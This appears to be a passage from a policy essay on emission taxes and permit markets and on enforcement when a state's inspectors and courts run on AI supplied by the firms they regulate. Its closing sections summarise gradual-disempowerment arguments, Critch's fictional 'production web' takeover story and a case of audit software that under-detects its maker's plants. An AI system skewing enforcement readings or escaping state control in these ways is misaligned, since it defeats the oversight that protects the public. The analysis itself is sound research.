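# Emission taxes and permits when the state's enforcers depend on the polluters' AI

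## What emission taxes and permits require of a state

An emission tax charges a firm a fixed sum for each tonne of pollution it releases. In a permit market, the state sets a limit on total tonnes, issues that many tradable permits, and forbids any firm to emit more than its permits cover. By the 1970s economists were recommending both as cheaper than telling every factory which equipment to install, and governments have since adopted them widely. In 2020, 61 carbon taxes and carbon markets were in operation or planned, covering about 22 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to World Bank figures reported in *The Poverty of Theory* (Boyd 2021).

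Emission taxes and permits have no effect on a firm that expects nobody to notice its emissions or make it pay for them. Economists have mostly taken for granted that the state can detect emissions and make firms pay.

### A firm that cuts to 60 tonnes

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who have no part in it. For example, smoke from a brickworks dirties the washing and gets into the lungs of people downwind. The owner doesn't pay for this harm, so has no financial reason to make less smoke. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959) developed the idea from the work of Alfred Marshall. Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou* recounts that he advocated taxing such activities to discourage them. A Pigouvian tax is a tax per unit of pollution equal to the harm that one more unit does.

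A hypothetical firm emits 100 tonnes a year when unregulated, and cutting its next tonne costs, in dollars, 100 minus its current emissions in tonnes. The next cut costs almost nothing at 100 tonnes, $20 at 80 tonnes and $40 at 60 tonnes. If the state imposes a tax of $40 a tonne, cutting is cheaper than paying the tax until emissions fall to 60 tonnes, so the firm stops there. It spends $800 on the 40 tonnes it cuts (an average of $20 each) and owes $2,400 in tax on the remaining 60. If each tonne does $40 of harm, the cuts spare the people downwind $1,600 worth.

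Permits give the same result. Suppose there are a hundred such firms and 6,000 emission permits, each a tradable right to emit one tonne. At a price of *p* dollars, each firm cuts the tonnes that cost it less than *p* to cut and wants permits for the remaining 100 − *p*. Total demand is 100 × (100 − *p*) permits, which equals 6,000 when *p* is 40. Each firm again emits 60 tonnes. The state sets the price under a tax and the quantity under permits, and learns the other from how the firms respond. When firms' costs differ, a single price has the further advantage that the firms that can cut cheaply do most of the cutting.

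This works best where every tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from, as with carbon dioxide. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, by a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that many other harms vary with their source, and adds that a uniform rate suits governments with limited information and enforcement powers. Even a uniform rate needs some enforcement, though. The firm in the example is $3,200 a year worse off than it was before the tax, so it would gain that much if it could go back to 100 tonnes and pay nothing. In a permit market, if nobody checks emissions, nobody needs a permit and the price falls to zero.

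### The enforcement chain

For the statutory $40 rate to produce the cut to 60 tonnes, somebody has to measure the emissions, assess what the firm owes, collect it, judge disputes, seize assets if the firm refuses to pay, and use force if it resists the seizure. These six steps make up the enforcement chain.

Measurement usually begins on the firm's own premises. The best-known example is the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Power companies had to install expensive equipment that measures emissions continuously, according to *Environmental Policy for Developing Countries* (2002), by the economist Clifford Russell and the environmental lawyer Ruth Greenspan Bell. Without a reading that somebody else can check, a firm can report whatever number it likes. Bell's 2003 paper for the OECD, *Choosing Environmental Policy Instruments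 in the Real World*, notes that a plant can switch off a monitor at an inconvenient moment as easily as it can switch off a scrubber, the device that takes sulphur out of the smoke. She had worked on a trial of sulphur dioxide trading in Taiyuan, a city of 2.7 million in China's coal belt, where the official figures rested on the firms' own reports and occasional tests of their chimneys. The firms also paid a levy on the emissions they reported, which gave them good reason to report less.

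Assessment determines what a firm owes for its emissions. A tax office multiplies the tonnes emitted by the tax rate, while a permit registry compares them with the permits the firm holds. In the sulphur dioxide scheme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave every permit a serial number, recorded each transfer and published the results so that competitors and campaigners could check them too. Without such records, a firm can sell permits it needs to cover its own emissions. New Jersey shut down its market in nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds after enforcers found that the largest seller was violating the pollution rules that applied to it. Bell presumes that the seller had therefore been selling suspect credits.

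The tax office or the environment agency collects the money or cancels the permits. Russell and Bell argue that this is harder than collecting a sales or income tax, because an auditor can trace sales and wages through records, but someone has to measure most pollution as the plant emits it. There is no obvious reason to expect a state that already struggles to collect ordinary taxes to do better with this one. A firm can also leave its tax unpaid and wait for inflation to shrink the debt.

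The state also needs courts and tribunals to settle disputes, such as when a firm says the monitor was faulty or a buyer of permits goes bankrupt before paying for them. Where these are missing or biased, every bill is open to negotiation. Bell reports that in Taiyuan the judges answered to the local people's congress, often the same body that controlled the province's industry.

If a firm loses in court and still does not pay, bailiffs, marshals or tax officers freeze its accounts and take its property. Without them, the court could not enforce its judgment. If the firm's guards block the officers, the police come, backed by the army if necessary. A firm that could safely ignore both the police and the army would have no need to cheat on its emissions, because it could pollute openly. A body that can impose its decisions on everyone in a territory, by force if needed, is a sovereign, and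 emission charges normally require one. Hardly any pollution case ends in force, because both sides know the state would win. That may be why Russell and Bell's list of what an emissions market needs does not include bailiffs or police. They do observe that American firms comply partly because they expect enforcement to be consistent and reliable, and the state's ability to seize property and use force is a large part of what makes that expectation reasonable.

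### How the enforcer dropped out of the theory

The worked example above leaves out inspection. The firm cuts to 60 tonnes because it assumes it will have to pay, and standard comparisons of policy instruments make much the same assumption. *When Is Command-and-Control Efficient?* (Cole and Grossman, 1999) re-examined ten studies that the economist Tom Tietenberg had summarised as proof that charges and permits cost less than direct regulation. Only one drew on real experience, and the rest were simulations or model forecasts. Several of the ten, including the one based on real experience, counted what firms spent on cutting pollution but not what the state spent on monitoring them.

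Some economists went further and presented the instruments as a way to do without an administration. Theodore Panayotou of Harvard argued in the 1990s that they shift responsibilities from bureaucrats to the market and need fewer officials than direct regulation does. Russell and Bell reply that American experience suggests the opposite, and later research has tended to support them. Boyd cites the legal scholar Lesley McAllister, who studied several working permit markets and concluded that running one may demand more of an agency than traditional regulation does. Boyd also complains that participants in the long debate over which instrument is best treated government as a box of tools and forgot the people and institutions that have to use them.

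Critics often trace this habit to Pigou. Their usual charge is that the Pigouvian model assumes an all-knowing and benevolent state. An essay from AIER (the American Institute for Economic Research) accepts this charge against Pigou's followers but rejects it against Pigou, who had made the critics' point himself in *Wealth and Welfare* in 1912. He repeated it in his best-known book, *The Economics of Welfare*, where he wrote that public authorities can be ignorant, can give way to pressure from one section of the public, and can be corrupted by private interests. A market failure therefore makes only a first case for intervention, and the full case depends on whether the agency that would intervene is fit to do so. He quotes an American report on public utilities which found that a city has to fight year after year to enforce a company's franchise agreement, against a company that keeps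 a permanent lobby.

Pigou worried about what enforcing officials know and whom they serve, but he ended the chapter fairly optimistic about both. He thought British government had become more honest and more capable over the previous century, and that commissions of experts with long appointments could escape most of the pressure of elections. The chapter deals with public control of industry in general, using tramways and electricity supply as examples, and its remedies are better officials and better committees. He did not consider a competent, honest commission that lacks the means to carry out its orders.

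### What a weak state can still enforce

Russell and Bell opposed the development banks, which in the 1990s were urging charges and permit markets on governments that lacked most of the institutions needed to run them. Pilot schemes in Kazakhstan, Poland and the Czech Republic produced a handful of managed trades and went no further. Russell and Bell recommend that such countries start with rules an inspector can check by looking, such as a requirement to install a particular device, and leave charges per tonne and tradable permits to the states with the strongest institutions. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Policy Innovations in Developing Countries* similarly concludes that permit and fee programmes need a strong regulator to measure emissions and enforce the limits, and that they have failed where regulators are weak.

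There is less evidence for this advice than its confident tone might suggest. Russell and Bell themselves say that developing countries' experience with these instruments is almost impossible to evaluate because so few candid reports exist. Bell's first-hand account of Taiyuan is one participant's view of a project with about two years of funding. There is also disagreement about which instrument to choose. Austaxpolicy's *One Carbon Policy Does Not Fit All* agrees that carbon pricing works less well without an institutional foundation, but finds that rigid emission limits are often even less effective. It recommends a plain carbon tax to governments that are still building their capacity, because a tax needs no trading market.

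Cole and Grossman attribute the same pattern to technology. In one of their stylised cases, cutting pollution is cheap but measuring it at the chimney is expensive, so the authorities know how dirty the air is but not who polluted it. A permit market never starts there, because the state cannot work out what each firm emits now or check later that it has stayed within its limit. An order to install scrubbers does work to some extent, because the state can see the scrubber and knows that it removes some sulphur, without needing an exact figure.

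Cole and Grossman argue that the United States lacked the measurements needed for emission taxes or permits when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. The whole country had 86 monitors for sulphur dioxide in the air and one for ozone. Measurement at individual chimneys was worse, and half of the state pollution agencies had budgets for fewer than ten posts. Congress instead ordered firms to install pollution-control equipment. Devices that measure a chimney's emissions continuously first appeared in the mid-1970s and had become affordable by 1990, when Congress set up the sulphur dioxide market. By November 1995, firms had transferred 23 million permits, worth about $2 billion.

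The timing fits well, but monitors cannot be the full explanation. President Nixon proposed a charge on sulphur dioxide within a year of the 1970 Act, and the head of the EPA testified strongly in its favour, so at least some people in government thought a charge workable with the equipment then available. Cole and Grossman also concede that habit and interest-group politics probably played a part. Their history establishes the more modest point that a state that cannot perform one step of the chain may still be able to regulate if it can find an instrument that does not need that step.

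### Unable or unwilling

Another of their cases, communist Poland, looks similar but has a different cause. Poland had strict environmental standards, some stricter than American ones, and charged fees and fines per unit of pollution. But the state rarely enforced them against its own enterprises, and those that did pay could count on the state budget to cover the loss. No choice of instrument helps here, because the state does not want to enforce either fees or orders to install scrubbers.

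Regulatory capture is a milder and more familiar form of this unwillingness, in which the regulator could act against an industry but prefers not to. Poland was an example after communism as well, when it lowered its pollution charges in the mid-1990s. Industry had protested as the charges rose towards a level that might have changed companies' behaviour.

Enforcement dependence is a different condition, in which a state cannot carry out some step of the enforcement chain without systems that the regulated firms or their allies supply. American officials faced a mild form of it in the late 1960s, when they had to ask companies to measure and report their own emissions. Most companies cooperated. Some replied that the figures did not exist or would be too burdensome to assemble, and officials suspected that some of these companies were simply unwilling. Honesty and determination did not help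 a regulator get a number that only the company could produce.

One way to tell capture from dependence is to ask what would fix it. Appointing officials who are more willing to confront firms can end capture, but it doesn't help a state that lacks equipment. A state can end its dependence by getting its own equipment, though a captured agency won't use it. Real cases often mix the two. Taiyuan relied on the firms' figures, which is a form of dependence, but its trading rules also limited the penalties. Firms were fined 3,000 to 8,000 yuan for each excess tonne, up to a total of 30,000 yuan a year (about $3,600). A plant therefore reached the cap somewhere between its fourth and tenth excess tonne and could emit the rest without further penalty. The cap was a policy choice, though national law had partly made it for the city. Dependence can also lead to capture, since officials who know they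 would lose a dispute with a firm learn not to start one. In both conditions, an outsider sees only that firms aren't fined and has to look further to find out why.

### The question about AI

The companies that made chimney monitors were usually not the power companies being monitored. AI could remove that separation at every step of enforcement at once. Suppose an AI company runs data centres on gas-fired electricity and owes an emission charge for it. Could the state still make the company pay if the tax office used the company's models to assess the charge, and the courts, police and army relied on them too?

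Some economists would call enforcement an ordinary design problem, solved by checking often enough and punishing heavily enough that cheating costs more than paying. Sceptics reply that a charge fails once the firms that owe it run the systems that would enforce it, because whoever controls inspection and collection has no penalty to fear. Others think that whom an AI system obeys matters more than who built it, so a state whose systems reliably try to do what it wants keeps its authority even over the firms that made them. Some doubt that a sovereign is necessary, since polluters might hold one another to an agreement, as states do with treaties, so long as each would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

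## The case that enforcement is an ordinary design problem

Economists who specialise in enforcement expect firms to cheat, but argue that the right mix of inspections and fines can keep an emission charge working even when many firms lie about their emissions. *Should we impose emissions taxes that firms evade?* (2010) observes that most of their models assume a regulator too weak to make every firm comply. Economists use these models to work out how much of the charge's effect remains, and find that a tax surprisingly often keeps all of it.

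### Probability and punishment

This way of thinking goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker wanted to explain crime without a special theory of criminals. He argued that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. The expected penalty deters people who are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains and losses. It is the chance that the state catches and punishes them multiplied by the size of the punishment. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine therefore deters a risk-neutral person as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine, because the expected penalty is $100 in both cases.

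But the two policies don't cost the state the same, because catching offenders takes police, judges and equipment, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the treasury. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. He noted that English-speaking countries had tended toward this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when convictions were rare and sentences harsh. He also saw limits to it. People who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and data on seven American felonies suggested that offenders, on balance, like risk. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems out of proportion.

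Becker treated crimes as a subset of the activities that harm third parties, so his method applied to pollution with little change. The firm in the earlier example emits 100 tonnes when unregulated and 60 tonnes under a tax of $40 a tonne. Each tonne it hides from the tax office saves it $40. Hiding a tonne loses the firm money on average if the expected penalty is more than $40. The state can achieve this with a penalty of just over $40 imposed every time, just over $80 imposed half the time, or just over $400 imposed one time in ten.

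### The firm hides tonnes before it emits more

Jon Harford's *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* (1978) showed that a tax the state enforces half the time can cut pollution as much as a fully enforced one.

In Harford's model the firm makes two choices. It decides how many tonnes to emit, *e*, and how many to report, *r*. It pays the tax *t* on the tonnes it reports. With probability *p* an inspector comes, finds the true figure and charges the firm θ(*e* − *r*), an amount that depends on how many tonnes it hid. The firm picks *e* and *r* to make the following total as small as possible:

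abatement cost + *t*·*r* + *p*·θ(*e* − *r*)

Suppose the charge for hiding *v* tonnes is 40*v* + *v*² dollars. The first term is the unpaid tax, and the second is a fine that grows faster than the number of hidden tonnes. An inspected firm would owe $500 if it had hidden 10 tonnes and $6,000 if it had hidden 60.

The firm hides emissions until the $40 it saves on one more hidden tonne equals the increase in its expected penalty, *p* × (40 + 2*v*). This happens when *v* is 20 × (1/*p* − 1), so if inspectors come half the time, the firm hides 20 tonnes.

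The decision about how much to emit is separate. Suppose the firm cuts one tonne and also reports one tonne less. It is hiding as much as before, so its expected penalty doesn't change, and it saves $40 in tax. The firm therefore keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost $40 to cut, which happens at 60 tonnes. The chance of an inspection doesn't affect this choice. This reasoning holds only while the firm still reports some emissions, because it has to be able to report one tonne less.

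| Chance of inspection | True emissions (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) | Tax paid on the report | Average payment after inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | $1,600 | $600 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| 0.2 | 65.7 | 0 | $0 | $1,389 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0 | $0 | $960 |
| 0.05 | 89.1 | 0 | $0 | $575 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

When the chance of inspection falls from 1 to 0.5, the tax the firm pays on its reported emissions drops by a third, from $2,400 to $1,600, and pollution doesn't change. Inspections recover $600 on average. At 0.25 the firm reports nothing but still emits only 60 tonnes. Below that it can't report any less, so only the expected penalty restrains it, and emissions rise towards 100 tonnes. A state could therefore miss three inspections in four without any increase in pollution, but it would lose revenue well before that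 point.

*Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance* (Sandmo 2002) applies this to a whole industry. Firms may hold different beliefs about how likely an inspection is, and some will hide far more emissions than others. But as long as each firm reports some emissions, it still cuts until cutting the next tonne would cost $40, so the firms that can cut cheaply still do most of the cutting. Disliking risk makes a firm hide less, but it doesn't change how much the firm emits.

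The shape of the penalty does matter. Sandmo's analysis implies that with a flat charge of $100 for each hidden tonne, the firm reports either all of its emissions or none. If the chance of inspection is 0.41, it reports all 60 tonnes, because the expected penalty of $41 per tonne exceeds the tax. If the chance is 0.39, it emits 61 tonnes and reports none. Pollution barely changes, but the tax office now has to raise all of its money through inspections. This is expensive, because an honest return costs little to process, while a disputed penalty may need an inspector, a lawyer and a judge.

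### A permit market weakens sooner

Permits don't have the same protection against weak enforcement, because a firm that expects to get away without permits wants fewer of them, and lower demand reduces their price.

Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, worked out the consequences. No firm will pay more for a permit than the expected penalty for going without one. In the earlier market of a hundred firms and 6,000 permits, the price settles at $40 a permit when everyone complies. If the state fines firms a flat $100 for each uncovered tonne and catches them a quarter of the time, the expected penalty is $25, so the permit price can't go above $25. Each firm then stops cutting when its emissions are down to 75 tonnes, because the next cut would cost it $25. Total emissions are 7,500 tonnes, against a cap of 6,000.

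Lowering the cap would not help here. If the state issued only 5,000 permits, firms would still risk a $25 expected penalty rather than make a cut that costs $30, and they would still emit 7,500 tonnes in total. The state has to raise the expected penalty to at least $40, either by catching 40 percent of violators or by raising the fine to $160.

A penalty that rises with the size of the violation makes it easier for the state to allow for cheating when it sets the cap. Suppose the state applies the schedule from the tax example, 40*v* + *v*², to each firm's uncovered tonnes and inspects half the time. The permit price falls to $30 and each firm emits 70 tonnes, while a taxed firm facing the same inspections and penalties would still emit 60. But a regulator who expects this cheating can issue 4,000 permits instead of 6,000. The price then returns to $40, and each firm holds 40 permits and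 emits 60 tonnes, 20 of them uncovered, which is the same outcome as under the tax.

A similar repair exists for fixed limits that firms cannot trade. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, studied firms that must report their own violations. If the state charges a constant sum for each excess tonne a firm admits to, and a separate penalty for lying, the firm lies about part of its excess but chooses its emissions as if it faced a plain tax.

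Malik was more worried about small markets, which he thought were likely to be the norm. When only a handful of firms trade, one firm's cheating can lower the permit price for everyone, which gives honest firms less reason to cut emissions. A firm that has just been fined may also rush to buy permits and push the price back up.

### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Becker's cheapest policy, rare inspections and enormous fines, has a limit that economists associate with Steven Shavell of Harvard. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so raising a fine that would already bankrupt it deters it no further.

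Suppose the 100-tonne firm is worth $100,000 and the state inspects one firm in a hundred. Cutting to 60 tonnes and paying the tax honestly costs the firm $3,200 a year. If it emits 100 tonnes and hides everything, it can lose at most its whole $100,000, and a 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $1,000. The firm therefore cheats, however large the legal fine. To deter it, the state must inspect at least 3.2 percent of the time. A firm worth only $10,000 would need inspecting about a third of the time, which gives owners a reason to put a dirty plant into a subsidiary with few assets.

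Governments also hesitate to use their largest penalties. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat could close a plant for breaking pollution rules, but closure was costly to impose, so they did it rarely and unpredictably, and most violators faced little punishment. Taiyuan's annual ceiling on fines, described earlier, also kept penalties low by design. Economists see these as reasons to rely on frequent detection and moderate fines. The state can also collect the money beforehand as an assurance bond, so that it already holds the fine when a firm breaks the rule.

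### Automatic penalties for American power companies

Congress designed the sulphur dioxide market so that a power company could hardly run short of permits without the Environmental Protection Agency finding out, because monitors measured its emissions continuously. The 1990 law also fixed the penalty at $2,000 (rising with inflation) for each ton emitted without a permit, and made the company give up one permit for each of those tons the following year. The agency did not have to bargain over the amount or prove that the extra pollution had harmed anyone.

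Permits traded up to November 1995 were worth about $87 each on average, based on the totals given earlier. Risking a $2,000 penalty to save $87 would have been worthwhile only if a company thought its chance of being caught was below about 4 percent. Every chimney had a monitor, so few companies could have believed their chance was that low.

This is good evidence that the design can work, but it comes from a country with strong courts and an experienced regulator. As the previous section described, Russell and Bell doubted that the design would transfer to other countries.

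### A randomised trial in Surat

The best test of that doubt comes from Surat, an industrial city of 7 million people in Gujarat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes a market there in particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from burning coal. The researchers designed the market with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator, and tested it in the first randomised trial of an emissions market.

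Under the old rules, inspectors occasionally visited plants and measured the concentration of dust in the chimney gas. Nearly every plant had some pollution-control equipment, as the rules required, but about three in ten exceeded the dust limit. For the trial, the board ordered 318 large plants to install continuous monitors. It then assigned 162 of them at random to a permit market and left 156 under the old rules. The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic.

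Each permit covered one kilogram of dust. The board gave out 80 percent of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and it kept the price between 5 and 100 rupees. The penalty for each uncovered kilogram was 200 rupees, twice the ceiling price. Permits traded at between 5 and 16 rupees. Even at 16 rupees, a plant would gain by holding too few permits only if it thought its chance of paying the penalty was below 8 percent.

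Plants also had to pay a deposit before trading, which was 200,000 rupees for most of them. The board took fines out of the deposit, and the plant then had to top it up. At 200 rupees a kilogram, a typical deposit covered the fine on 1,000 kilograms, roughly what an average plant emitted in a month, so the board already held enough to punish an average plant that bought no permits at all. When a monitor stopped sending data, the board filled in the missing readings with high figures, and it used higher ones the more data was missing.

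Two plants emitted more than their permits covered in the first period. One emitted 3,928 kilograms with permits for 3,456, paid the fine and topped up its deposit. The other emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456 and had never posted its deposit, so the board ordered it to close. The plant then posted the deposit, paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost, and reopened after two weeks.

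After that there was little to enforce, because plants held enough permits in 99 percent of cases, counting each plant in each period separately. The figure is 97 percent without some extra permits that the board gave to plants that had closed during the pandemic. The rules had filled in those plants' missing readings with high numbers. Before the trial, only 66 percent of the same plants had met the old limit on concentration, but that was a different rule, so comparing the market with the control group is more informative. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less dust than the control group, and Greenstone and his colleagues estimate that trading lowered the cost of keeping pollution to a given level by 11 percent.

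Better enforcement explains only part of that drop. The cap turned out stricter than the old rules, and the board tightened it from 280 tonnes a month to 170 when permits proved cheap. The researchers also sat on the committee that oversaw the market, so the trial doesn't show how a board would manage without them. The institutions also took years to set up. The team first proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, and India had no technical standards for the monitors until 2013.

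Still, the result counts against the view that states with poor enforcement records should avoid permit markets. Gujarat already had the simpler equipment rules that Russell and Bell recommended for such states, and plants installed the required equipment but still polluted above the limit. In a research brief, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would bring benefits worth at least 25 times the cost. Gujarat has since begun setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

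An earlier trial in the same programme is just as important for the argument about AI. Before the market opened, the researchers tested the monitors alone, again assigning plants at random, and found no effect on emissions. The board now had continuous readings from plants it had long struggled to observe, but monitoring changed behaviour only when a reading led to a fine. In this trial readings could not lead to fines, because Indian rules allowed the board to penalise a plant only on the basis of a sample taken in person. The board could use the monitors only to decide where to send inspectors.

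### AI as a cheaper inspector

Becker expected technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping, lie detectors and computers to make enforcement cheaper. He quotes a figure that wages made up 85 to 90 percent of American police costs at the time, so anything that saved officers' time reduced the largest part of those costs. Pollution inspectors are expensive for the same reason, since someone has to drive to the plant, climb to the chimney and take a sample.

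AI can save much of that labour by choosing where inspectors go. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants hide large amounts of pollution, and the regulator has enough staff for 100 visits a year. If it picks plants at random, each cheat has a 10 percent chance of a visit. Software that compares each plant's report with satellite images, fuel deliveries and the records of similar plants might flag 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest plants, or about 93 plants in all. The same staff could visit every flagged plant, so a cheat's chance of a visit would rise to 90 percent. In the tax example above, this increase would lead a firm that emits 80 tonnes and reports none to emit 60 and report almost 58.

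How the software chooses inspection targets affects how much firms cut their emissions. Sandmo considered a regulator who is more likely to inspect firms that report low emissions. A firm that cuts a tonne and reports a tonne less then raises its chance of inspection, so the cut is worth less than $40 to it and it cuts too little. If visible pollution makes an inspection more likely instead, the firm has an extra reason to cut and may cut more than it would under the tax alone. The tax works as intended when the chance of inspection depends only on the gap between a firm's actual and reported emissions. In the past, regulators could rarely base inspections on that gap because they had no independent estimate of a firm's emissions. Satellites and machine learning can now provide a rough estimate for many plants.

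A high average hit rate can also hide a weakness, because it keeps every firm worried only if the 10 percent of cheats that the software misses are random. If they are the firms that burn at night or under cloud, others will learn to do the same, and their chance of a visit will fall to almost nothing. Regulators can guard against this by keeping some visits random and retraining the software on what those visits find.

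Surat's experience with monitors suggests that software saves work only in the early steps of enforcement. It can handle the first step by finding a polluter, and perhaps the second if it also calculates the bill. The law still has to allow its output as evidence, and somebody has to collect the fine.

### Taxing AI companies through the existing tax office

If AI makes enforcement cheaper, the companies that make it might look convenient to tax, and Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that they are. Faivre and Cen want to tax AI to discourage harmful activity, share AI's gains and costs more evenly, and pay for oversight. The taxes they consider include charges on data centres' electricity and water, on computing time, and on the tokens that models process.

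Much of Faivre and Cen's case for an AI tax rests on enforcement. New rules for AI often need auditors and testing methods that barely exist yet, and governments struggle to hire the experts, who can earn more in industry. A tax needs fewer new institutions because companies already file returns and governments already assess, collect, audit and enforce taxes. Tax authorities also have records on many AI firms and can check new returns against them. Faivre and Cen conclude that a government could start an AI tax fairly quickly.

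The argument is strongest for a charge on electricity. Utilities meter the power that a data centre buys, and they have their own reason to measure it accurately because they bill for it. The tax office can therefore start from a figure that the taxpayer did not produce. Virginia's legislature has already approved a tax that Faivre and Cen believe is the first in America tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

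Faivre and Cen acknowledge several difficulties. It is hard to separate electricity used for AI from electricity used for other computing. A company may move its computing to a place with lower taxes, or build its own data centres to escape a tax on rented ones. AI companies also have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, a familiar form of regulatory capture. But Faivre and Cen treat the tax office itself as an asset the state already has, and do not discuss what would happen if it ran on software from the companies it was taxing.

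### The auditor works for the state

The earlier work makes the same assumption. Sandmo assumes that an inspection always reveals a firm's true emissions. Malik assumes that inspections come without warning and that a firm can't change its emissions during one. *Toward a Pigouvian State*, by the American law professors Masur and Posner, argues that regulators should use Pigouvian taxes far more widely and lists five obstacles to doing so: the difficulty of valuing harm, weak political support, the bad name of taxes, the legal habit of leaving taxation to Congress, and cautious officials. The list does not include firms that the state cannot compel to pay.

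These papers are about states whose inspectors, tax collectors and courts answered to the government, and for such states it is reasonable to concentrate on how many inspections to pay for. Their results also hold when enforcement fails fairly often. Suppose inspectors reach a firm half the time and find the truth on 90 percent of visits, and the state wins 90 percent of the resulting cases and collects the money in 90 percent of those. If these failures are independent, the firm's chance of paying is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.36. That is above 0.25, so the firm in the tax example still emits 60 tonnes, though it reports only about 25 of them.

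But because the chances are multiplied together, the result is zero if any one step never works. For example, inspectors who always find the truth won't deter a firm that knows nobody will collect the fine.

Economists can treat an inspector's dishonesty as another offence. The state can recheck a sample of inspections and punish anyone who falsified a reading, using Becker's method to set the chance of a recheck and the size of the punishment. This can work even on auditors whom the polluters hire and pay, provided that the recheckers are loyal to the state and can find out what happened. Adding another layer of checks doesn't remove this requirement, because the new checkers must meet it too.

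In Harford's model, the state chooses *p*, the chance that a hidden tonne leads to a penalty, and the firm takes it as given. If the firm could choose *p*, it would set it to zero, report nothing and emit 100 tonnes.

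## The case that the instruments fail when the regulated firms run the enforcers

An AI company that supplies the tax office's audit software may be able to lower *p* for its own plants, even though it doesn't set *p* outright. The argument that emission charges would then fail draws on writing about a broader fear that people could gradually lose control of their institutions without any machine seizing power.

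### A state that no longer needs its people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, fill the army and police, and staff the offices and courts. If AI takes over most of this work, a government can neglect its citizens and lose little.

A government has less reason to keep workers healthy and educated if it relies on taxes on AI companies rather than on wages. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. But a state can depend on companies for money and still keep its power over them. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, and by 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought out the American owners of Aramco. These takeovers were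 easier because the oil companies didn't run either country's courts or armies.

Soldiers and police officers have also limited governments, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not have to persuade anyone to use force, and Kulveit and his co-authors think such forces could hold off a revolution. In the legal system, politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. AI might then carry out much of the law, though people would still be formally sovereign.

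Kulveit and his co-authors write about citizens losing influence over the state, but the same reasoning suggests that someone else gains it. Tax clerks, bailiffs and soldiers could always obstruct a government by refusing to work, but few of them owed it emission charges, and no single company employed them all. If one company's AI systems replaced them, that company would have their combined power to refuse, and it might also be a polluter.

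Constitutional writers have worried more about states that are too strong than too weak. *The Secular Decline of the American State* (Sitaraman, 2025) counts the ability to stop private wrongdoing as one element of a state. It argues that a state must have this power before anyone asks how to limit it, since a state without power needs no limits. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the state is already diminishing as Palantir and similar companies become embedded in health, tax and defence departments. That is a broad claim, because a company can work inside a department without being able to change its decisions.

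### Critch's Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes an extreme version of this fear. In his story, software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind, and soon the automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

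Enforcement then breaks down step by step. The companies switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the trail of payments. Courts can't find a harm to act on, because under competition law the harm must be to consumers, and the companies keep selling them cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies must stop, their facilities are well defended and people can't live without them. Farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which machines don't need, run out or become unusable, and humanity dies out. In Pigou's terms this is an enormous externality, and the textbook remedy would be a tax on depleting the oxygen, but nobody in the story could collect it.

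In another version the auditors do better. Some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand regular, detailed reports on spending. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, officials find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Better measurement doesn't help these governments, because acting on it would do them too much harm.

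Critch wrote this fictional story to show that competition can lead to the same end whichever company or agency takes each step. It isn't evidence that this end is likely. It also leaves unclear why the companies' AI would stop serving the shareholders, who also need oxygen, which Critch debated with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. The companies in the story become more powerful than the state's enforcers without ever supplying them with AI, but a company that did supply them could escape an emissions charge with far less power.

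### False measurement, refusal and lost credibility

The simplest way for the instruments to fail is false measurement, in which the inspection system produces figures that favor its supplier. The software in the earlier example missed five of the 50 cheating plants. If all five belonged to the company that made the software, a tax office that looked only at the 90 percent success rate would still be satisfied. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if the company's engineers had used their own plants as examples of normal operation when they trained the model.

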